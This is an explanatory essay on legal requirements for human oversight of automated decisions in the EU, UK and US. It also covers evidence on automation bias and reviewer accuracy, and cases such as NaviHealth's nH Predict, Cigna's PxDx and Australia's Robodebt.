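Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This applies whether or not a person makes the final decision. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. Annex III lists many high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment, creditworthiness assessments, public benefits, policing and border control.

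The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. In any particular situation, they must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

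These abilities have to be appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances. Stopping a program that sorts job applications leaves the applications in a queue, but stopping software that helps run a gas network might cause an accident, so a "safe state" takes much more work to design there.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The two checkers will tend to make the same mistakes, because they look at the same blurred image and know that the system has proposed a match. If each missed one false match in ten, they would both miss one in a hundred if their mistakes were unrelated, but probably more because their mistakes overlap.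 EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

Organisations that use high-risk systems, which the Act calls deployers, have duties of their own under Article 26. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. This division of work makes sense because a provider can build an override button, but only the employer can make sure that employees aren't penalised for using it.

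The EU has moved the start of these requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so deployers have time to prepare. A law-firm commentary in the National Law Review advises companies to set up procedures and documentation now. It also notes that a recruitment system may be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision.

### Effective oversight and "not solely automated"

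Baum and Laux argue that Article 22, as worded, depends on whether a person was present in the decision, while Article 14 depends on whether a person was an effective overseer. The difference is somewhat smaller in court, since the Amsterdam judges required more of Uber than the presence of two employees. But an organisation can still satisfy one rule while breaking the other.

Suppose a bank's software refuses loans without anyone reading the files, while a well-trained risk manager monitors the results and can suspend the system. The manager's monitoring might count as effective oversight under the AI Act, but each refusal is still a solely automated decision, so the bank needs an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR. At another bank, an officer reads every file and sometimes overrules the score, but nobody has told her that the model is unreliable for self-employed people. A court might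 well accept that she makes the decisions, even though her employer has not prepared her to oversee the system.

Article 22 does not apply to a decision that a person meaningfully reviews, but the AI Act applies to a high-risk system however good its human oversight is. A deployer may still be tempted to cut back on oversight, but it cannot escape the Act by naming someone as the decision-maker.

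Oversight can also improve a system without helping the individual applicant. Baum and Laux distinguish real-time supervision from periodic review and from limits that people set in advance. If the bank audits its refusals every Friday, it may find a fault and correct the model for the following week, but an applicant it refused on Monday gains nothing unless someone reopens the case. Baum and Laux recommend spreading oversight across several people, partly so that someone independent can examine the overall pattern. This helps find faults in the system, but an applicant with unusual circumstances still needs an individual review.

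### The United Kingdom, California and Colorado

Other places have borrowed the idea of a meaningful reviewer but attach different consequences to it.

| Law | What triggers it | What the reviewer or overseer must know and be able to do | What the affected person can demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Have the authority and competence to change the decision; consider all relevant data | Under the contract and consent exceptions: human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision |
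| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (Annex III systems from 2 December 2027) | Use of a high-risk system, even if a person decides | Understand the system's limits; interpret, disregard or reverse its output; stop it | Notice that the system is in use and, for many decisions, an explanation of its role |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Take a meaningful part in the decision; the Act gives no full checklist | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the decision |
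| California's privacy regulations (from 2027) | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a significant decision | Know how to interpret and use the output; analyse it with other relevant information; have authority to change the decision | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out with exceptions, one of which requires a human appeal |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Technology that materially influences a consequential decision, even if a person decides | Have training and authority; consider primary evidence; understand the output's main factors and limits; not default to the output | Notice, an explanation after an adverse outcome, correction of factual errors, and human review where commercially reasonable |

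The UK kept the EU's test for which decisions are covered but relaxed the rules that apply to them. Companies may now automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the EU's three exceptions, if they offer the safeguards in the table. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data. Mills & Reeve point out that the looser rules would not necessarily have made Uber's deactivations lawful, because a company that relies on its legitimate interests must still tell people about automated decisions and let them obtain a human review.

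This arrangement gives a British company less reason to use a nominal reviewer, since it can often automate openly. It could still avoid the cost of appeals by claiming that an employee took part. Under the Act, anyone judging whether a person was meaningfully involved must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. Such regulations could give companies more certainty than the Amsterdam ruling did, but a government could also use them to set a very low standard.

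The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has concentrated on hiring. After talking to some employers, it concluded that automation brought significant benefits, especially early in recruitment, but that human involvement needed to be more consistent. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) summarises the ICO's draft guidance, which was open for consultation until 29 May 2026. Under the draft, employers should assess carefully how much people are involved, and be cautious about letting tools make final decisions rather than only analyse candidates' data. The ICO also expects employers to test for bias regularly, with monthly reviews, and to tell candidates how to challenge a decision. Monthly reviews could reveal that a tool rejects too many older applicants, which a recruiter would struggle to notice when looking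 at one application at a time.

California uses "substantially replace" where the GDPR has "solely", but according to the Mondaq guide, the two standards will probably have much the same effect. A person's involvement exempts the technology from California's rules only if that person knows how to use the output, reviews it, and has authority to change the decision. Companies therefore have much the same incentive as in Europe to claim that their staff are involved.

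If the rules do apply, a person can usually opt out of the automated decision before the company makes it. The company can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who meets similar conditions. The rules also make exceptions for hiring and for allocating work and pay. An employer loses the hiring exception if its tool does not work for the employer's purposes, is unrelated to applicants' ability to do the job, or discriminates on protected grounds. An employer with the exception must still give applicants notice and access to information.

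Colorado has done the most to remove the incentive to appoint a human reviewer in name only. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, reports that the governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026, replacing the state's 2024 AI law weeks before that law was due to take effect. The new act covers technology whose output is more than a trivial factor in a consequential decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. A bank is therefore still covered if its officer reads every file but relies partly on a score. Connecticut's new rules on employment technology take a similar approach, according to the Mondaq guide.

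The Colorado act also has the most detailed definition of a reviewer. She must be trained, have the power to approve, modify or override the decision, and consider the relevant primary evidence that is available. In a loan case, that would presumably be the payslips and bank statements the software used to calculate the score. She must have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the main factors behind it, but she doesn't need the source code. She also must not "default to the system output". This last condition is hard to prove because it concerns how she thinks, while the others can be checked from job descriptions, training records and what her screen shows.

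A company must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. The attorney general must adopt rules on the right to review by 1 January 2027, and these may narrow the phrase. A company that refuses someone a loan or a job must explain the technology's role in plain language within thirty days. The person can have factual errors in their data corrected, but the act does not require the company to correct a prediction or score.

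Colorado's act would give little protection to some of the people in the European cases. It excludes technologies used for fraud prevention, and its employment provisions cover work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. For both reasons, it probably wouldn't cover a ride-hailing driver who works as an independent contractor and loses an account over suspected fraud.

People the act does cover cannot sue under it. Only the attorney general can enforce the review and disclosure rights. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company sixty days to fix a violation before acting, unless the violation was knowing or repeated or cannot be fixed. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for this work in the first fiscal year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

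## How often reviewers catch a system's errors

Colorado's definition, like Europe's, describes what a reviewer must know and be able to do. A reviewer can meet it without making decisions more accurate, because people who correct a system's errors also overturn some of its correct outputs.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose software makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share e of them wrong. Reviewers check every output, catch a share d of the errors, and wrongly overturn a share f of the correct outputs. The final errors are those the reviewers missed plus those they introduced:

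final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 loan decisions, a bank's software gets 5% wrong (e = 5%), which is 500 errors. Reviewers catch and fix 40% of these (d = 40%), or 200, and miss the other 300. They also overturn 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions (f = 2%), which adds 190 errors. The bank ends up with 490 wrong decisions, ten fewer than it would have had without review.

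Review reduces errors only if the final error rate is below e, which means that (1 − e)f must be smaller than ed. Dividing both sides by ef gives the break-even condition:

d/f > (1 − e)/e

In other words, more than half of the overrides have to be right. At an error rate of 5%, reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. The bank's reviewers are 20 times as likely, so they barely help. The condition gets harder to meet as software improves:

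| System's error rate (e) | d/f must exceed | If reviewers catch 40% of errors, f must stay below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

A reviewer who improved last year's software can therefore make this year's less accurate, without having become any worse at the job.

The number of overrides is weak evidence of whether reviewers help. The bank's reviewers changed 390 of 10,000 decisions, which a court might take as a sign of independent judgement, but only 200 of those changes were right. The bank has to find out which overrides were correct, and that is difficult when it never sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

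The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. In cancer screening, missing a tumour is usually much worse than calling a healthy woman back for another scan. If a missed error does five times as much harm as one that a reviewer introduces, the required ratio at a 5% error rate falls from 19 to 3.8. The values of d and f also tend to rise together, because a more suspicious reviewer overturns more decisions, both right and wrong.

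### Automation bias in the flight simulator

Automation bias makes reviewers catch fewer of a system's errors. It leads to errors of commission, as when a loan officer confirms a system's mistaken refusal, and errors of omission, as when a fraud investigator misses a case because she opens only the files that software has flagged.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes how 80 students flew a simulated flight on a desktop computer, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half had an aid that prompted them when a gauge or the map called for a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for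 six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none, although the gauges or map contradicted each instruction.

Yet the students with the aid gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 compared with 83.68 for the others. They got about eleven more right on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, but they were a poor backup when it failed, getting about six fewer right on the other twelve.

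They underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions, which suggests some had stopped treating checking as their job.

Professionals made mistakes similar to those of students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which pilots received a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. In a separate study, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

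### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI system. They rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The system's suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, so that the radiologists would trust it, and wrong for twelve of the other forty.

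*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers.

These results supply the formula's values for d, a reader's accuracy on wrong suggestions, and f, the reader's error rate on correct ones. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the last forty mammograms, inexperienced readers end up with an error rate of about 38%, compared with 30% if they had copied every suggestion. Very experienced readers end up at about 29%, roughly one percentage point better than copying. No real AI produced the suggestions, and the researchers chose how many would be wrong, so the calculation is a reason for caution about relying on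 reviewers but doesn't show how well any product performs.

A later study in the journal *Radiology* examined cases where the AI missed a cancer, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. In these cases, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also looked less closely at these scans. This suggests that many readers missed the cancer because they searched less thoroughly, not because they noticed it and then deferred to the AI.

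Experience may protect reviewers better against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged twenty brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only thirty ratings, so one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could account for much of the difference.

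Some laboratory results probably exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that fitted their work. Five of the studies that found bias recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in outcomes such as whether a defendant would reoffend. That objection does not apply to the mammography experiments, which tested radiologists. A loan officer with two hundred refusals to get through may also be more like the online workers than the radiologists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with AI, and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability.

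### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

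The second comparison is more useful to a bank deciding whether to add a reviewer to accurate software. If the law bars the bank from letting software decide alone, the first comparison matters too, because the bank must then choose between an officer who has a score and one who doesn't.

Compared with the better of the two working alone, combinations of a person and an AI lost most when the AI was the better performer (g = −0.54) and gained when the person was (g = 0.46). One set of experiments shows this pattern across tasks that shared the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%). People scored 55% alone at spotting fake hotel reviews and 69% with the AI, so they changed more of its correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse. They scored 81% alone at classifying pictures of birds and 90% with the AI, which means they corrected at least 63% of its errors, even if they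 never changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) go too far in *Humanwashing* when they infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. The loss is relative to the AI working alone, so people with a better AI can still outperform people with a worse one. People also gained more over working alone when the AI was better than they were at the task.

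Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. They found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Its confidence interval overlaps with that of the earlier estimate, so it does not establish that the losses have grown. AI agents also searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only thirty papers at each stage.

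Doctors' experience with language models has been similar. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, from 2024, doctors with GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but spent more time on them. In the third, from 2026, AI helped doctors whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in either of the later trials. These total scores do not separate d from f, so a hospital cannot use them to determine whether its doctors are missing the model's errors or rejecting its good advice.

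### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies require, and that requiring it anyway gives flawed systems unearned legitimacy. An agency can justify adopting a doubtful algorithm by saying that a person will review its outputs, and both the agency and the vendor can blame that person when the algorithm causes harm.

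In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a computed score of a defendant's risk of reoffending at sentencing. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and said that the score could not determine the sentence. It expected judges to use their discretion, but judges cannot learn from a warning how much to adjust a particular score, or in which direction.

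Green's first objection does not hold in every case. The people who classified birds corrected most of the AI's errors, and the most experienced aneurysm readers ignored false alarms. Green concedes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many erroneous risk scores. They may have caught these errors because they had information about the families that the scores did not capture. Reviewers who have only the software's inputs have less information for correcting its errors.

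These cases don't weaken his second objection, and the arithmetic strengthens it. In Michigan, 93% of the fraud findings that nobody reviewed were wrong. At that error rate the break-even ratio is below 0.08, so staff who overturned findings at random would have improved the results. Review improves accuracy most easily when the software is least fit for use. An agency could therefore report truthfully that its reviewers had removed thousands of errors, even though it should have switched the system off.

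But Michigan had no reviewer for those cases. Without an oversight rule, an agency may run the same system unchecked instead of abandoning it. Whether such rules do harm overall therefore depends on how many systems agencies would have rejected without them, and a few examples are not enough to estimate that number.

Green wants to shift the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to democratic review and approval. The agency would therefore have to estimate the formula's e, d and f before anyone's benefits depended on them.

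This demand is sensible, but a short trial could overstate how well reviewers will catch errors a year later. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people came to rely more on systems that simply gave them answers. When those systems later made mistakes, people missed even obvious ones. He gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. An agency could check for it by repeating its measurements after reviewers have grown used to the software.

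### Helping the individual reviewer

A bank can hide the score until the officer has recorded her own decision. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI models that check software for security flaws, cites research in which such "cognitive forcing" reduced over-reliance. Green also accepts that deciding first can help. But the benefit may be small, because in the trial where AI gave either the first or the second opinion, doctors improved under both arrangements.

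People can also defer to a system after making their own judgment. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, then reassessed them with AI and gave reasons for any change. Some changed a rating because the AI flagged something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. Deciding first still leaves a record of what the officer thought before she saw the score, the sort of evidence Uber lacked in Amsterdam. But she has to work through the whole file, so the software saves her little time.

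Skitka's second experiment tested several measures against automation bias on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions, while those who had learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one or adding a second crew member. None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed.

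The training result is encouraging for the AI Act, which expects overseers to stay aware of automation bias. The result for pairs is less encouraging for the Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match. However, the Act requires them to verify the match separately, whereas the co-pilots in the experiment sat beside the pilot and had multiplication problems to do.

The evidence on whether AI explanations help is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they had no significant effect. In the 2026 one, Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone when the AI provided explanations, but they treat that result as exploratory because the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained errors.

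These findings are compatible. An explanation that persuades people to follow the system more often lowers both d and f. If the system is usually right, their results improve even though they catch fewer of its mistakes. To raise d, an explanation has to make errors easier to find. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, an officer can easily check "Refused because of two missed payments in March" against the March statement, but can't easily check a list of forty weighted factors.

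An employer could also slip known errors into the queue, but it would have to remove every one before it reached a real applicant. If a reviewer catches 20 out of 50 planted errors, her d is about 40%, give or take 14 percentage points. Adding outputs known to be correct would give an estimate of f. The flight and mammography experiments used deliberate errors to measure people this way, but they did not test whether planting errors makes reviewers more alert over time. Alertness alone might not help, because someone who expects more errors may also overturn more correct outputs. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) studied a related question by giving radiologists a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening.

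Giving reviewers fewer cases is the most obvious remedy, but little research has measured whether it works. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green on overseers who have many cases to review and little time. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops recorded how participants approached the task and felt about it, but did not compare their accuracy under different caseloads.

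The participants' preference makes arithmetical sense. Suppose the bank can identify 1,000 doubtful decisions out of its 10,000, and these contain 300 of the 500 errors. If reviewers check only those, with the same d of 40% and f of 2%, they fix 120 errors and introduce 14. That leaves 394 wrong decisions, compared with 490 when reviewers checked everything, and takes a tenth of the work. Doubtful cases may also be harder for people, which would reduce the gain. Nobody would review the decisions containing the other 200 errors, so the applicants affected would still need a way to ask for a review.

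## How targets and workload turn review into approval

A reviewer who spots an error may still let it stand if correcting it would count against her at work, or if she has thirty other files waiting. Experiments on automation bias mostly leave out these pressures, because participants can reject a machine's suggestion without consequences for themselves. In a real organisation, managers decide what the consequences are for the reviewer, how many files she gets, and whether someone above her can reverse her decision.

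### Frances Walter's 16.6 days

In June 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. She had a Medicare Advantage plan, a privately run but taxpayer-funded alternative to Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired NaviHealth to manage nursing home care. In *Finalist*, four investigations for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) used company and court records to trace how she lost her coverage.

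NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of six million earlier patients. It estimated that Walter would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. Case managers, who are mostly nurses and therapists, usually run the software. One showed the reporters how she answered questions on a screen, such as how much trouble the patient had eating with a spoon, and got an estimate within minutes.

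NaviHealth repeatedly cited its estimate for Walter when assessing whether she still qualified for coverage. Two days before the denial, a medical director at the company cited the 16.6-day estimate again when asserting that she had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. On the 17th day, Security Health Plan stopped paying, having concluded that she could return to the apartment where she lived alone. According to her medical notes, her pain was at the top of the scale and she could not dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help.

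While she fought the denial, Walter spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. More than a year later, a federal judge called the denial "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars for over three weeks of treatment. She died in December 2022.

The medical director made a claim about Walter's recovery, but the estimate was about other people. Even if nH Predict is right on average, many patients like her will need longer than it predicts, and someone has to examine her to find out whether she is one. Past stays are also a poor measure of recovery. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told the reporters that some patients leave because they can no longer pay. Software that learns from those patients will predict early discharges for others like them, whether or not they have recovered.

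The doctor who reviewed Walter's case reached a conclusion that contradicted the notes and matched the software's date. Formally, the review fit NaviHealth's account of its process. The company says it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan, and does not use the software to make them. The review was also roughly what European regulators ask for, because the doctor had the authority to keep her covered and assessed her against the criteria.

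### The 1% target

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020. Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that in 2022 the company wanted case managers to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the length nH Predict projected. In 2023 it lowered the figure to less than 1%. These targets came too late to explain what happened to Walter, but they show how a company can make its staff follow an estimate it officially calls a guide.

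The company calculated the figure across all of a case manager's patients. If the software allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay 101. If one of them then caught pneumonia and needed five extra days, the other nine would have to leave a total of four days early, or the case manager would miss the target. NaviHealth says it did not apply the target to the care of any individual patient, but every extension used up some of the allowance.

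The change from 3% to 1% may not show exactly how much stricter the company became. The 2023 figure included "short stays", in which a patient soon went back to hospital or chose to recover at home, while the 2022 document did not mention them. A patient who returned to hospital on the third day of a ten-day allotment would free seven days for other patients, so a relapse could improve a case manager's results under this measure.

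Former case managers told the reporters that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late, which she blamed on her workload. Another case manager had 27 patients and had recently handled 40 in one week. She said nobody could properly gather the records and make the calls for that many people.

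Case managers could recommend a longer stay, but one of NaviHealth's doctors made the final decision. In 2021, staff complained that doctors were ending coverage for patients who still needed antibiotics through a drip. A supervisor replied that one of the doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later said the company had not known of these complaints and that it trained its doctors to read every document.

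UnitedHealth denies using the tool, or encouraging employees to use it, to refuse care. It says that medical directors make all adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that the target was one of several performance measures. The documents are good evidence that the target existed. The evidence that it changed decisions comes mainly from a few former employees, most of them anonymous, and doesn't show how many patients lost coverage as a result.

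The software may also have done some good. Several former employees found it useful for understanding what patients needed and objected only to how managers applied it. Nursing homes had long profited from keeping people longer than necessary, and most patients would rather be at home. A paper by NaviHealth's parent company reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care, but some of those savings could have come from cutting days that patients needed.

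### The case against UnitedHealth

Patients and families are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict in *Lokken*, a case they filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used the program to deny care in violation of their insurance agreements (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). One plaintiff is the estate of Carol Clemens, whose story Ziegler (2026) tells in the *Columbia Law Review*. Clemens entered a nursing facility after a life-threatening collapse. Ten days later, when she could not eat solid food or walk without help, she learned that her insurer would not pay for her to stay. She appealed, and the insurer turned her down a day later.

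The court dismissed most of the claims but let two go ahead, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, according to the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2025). UnitedHealth then asked to deal with the named plaintiffs' own cases before any wider exchange of evidence. Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* explains that the court refused because splitting the process would probably cause more disputes. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial* reports that in March 2026 the court granted at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories of documents. Such documents could help show how often medical directors departed from the projected date, which the STAT investigation could not establish.

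UnitedHealth Group denies the central allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September. At that point the court had not certified the case as a class action, and its *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. No court had yet decided whether the software replaced the doctors' judgement.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

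At NaviHealth, somebody usually spoke to the patient, but in March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, another large US insurer, were rejecting claims without opening patients' files. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) described a system called PxDx, which compared the treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for that treatment. If they did not match, a doctor signed off the denial, often as part of a batch. Over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

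Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said PxDx sped up payment for routine tests. It also said the check does not deny anyone care because it happens after treatment. That does distinguish it from Walter's case, though the patient may still have to pay the bill.

If a claim calls for medical judgement, 1.2 seconds is far too short for a doctor to review it. That could be enough time to confirm that two codes don't match, but then the software has made the decision and the doctor's signature adds nothing. Patients have sued over the practice, and Georgetown Law's *Declaratory and injunctive relief enjoining claim handling practices* listed their case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, as pending in California in May 2025.

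### Robodebt

Australia's government went further and took officials out of the checking process. Its Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was used to find people who had been overpaid welfare. Previously, when someone's tax records didn't match the income they had reported, officials investigated before claiming a debt, for example by asking the employer. Under Robodebt, software could calculate the debt from the tax records alone.

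The calculation relied on income averaging. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figure often covered a whole year, so the software spread it evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. She is entitled to the full A$500 and owes nothing.

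Averaging assigns her an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had no job. The software therefore cuts her entitlement by half of A$900, or A$450, leaving A$50. Over 13 fortnights, it calculates a debt of A$5,850. Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and concealed it would owe the same amount. Both have the same annual income, so that figure cannot show which one was overpaid.

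Only records of her fortnightly earnings could settle the question, and the scheme left her to find them. She might need payslips from an employer she had left years before. If she did not reply, or could not find them, the department could treat the average as her income. Someone who had moved house and never saw the letter could end up with a debt in the same way as someone who had cheated. Michigan's fraud system treated a failure to reply similarly.

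A minister said in 2022 that Robodebt had unlawfully raised about $1.2 billion (apparently in US dollars) from 433,000 people, according to TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients*. A court had approved a settlement of about the same size in 2021. The scheme was also linked to several suicides, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*.

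The Royal Commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. They were five senior public servants and Scott Morrison, who had been minister for social services before becoming prime minister. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* reports that the anti-corruption body declined to investigate in June 2024, partly because it expected to find little new evidence and had no power to punish anyone. The anti-corruption body began an investigation after all in April 2025 and published its findings in March 2026.

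The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* says that two of the public servants engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials in another department who were preparing the proposal for a Cabinet committee in 2015. Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, during an inquiry into the scheme in 2017. The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Criminal courts cannot use key admissions that people made during the commission's investigation.

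The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. In his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), he says this clears him of the Royal Commission's allegation that he misled Cabinet. The NACC applied a legal definition of corruption to a few specific events, so clearing someone did not mean they had managed the scheme well.

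The Public Service Commission separately investigated breaches of public service rules. By June 2024, it had found breaches by four serving and three former public servants and was still investigating seven others, The Canberra Times reports. Agency heads could impose penalties ranging from reprimands and fines to demotion, but they could not demote people who had already left.

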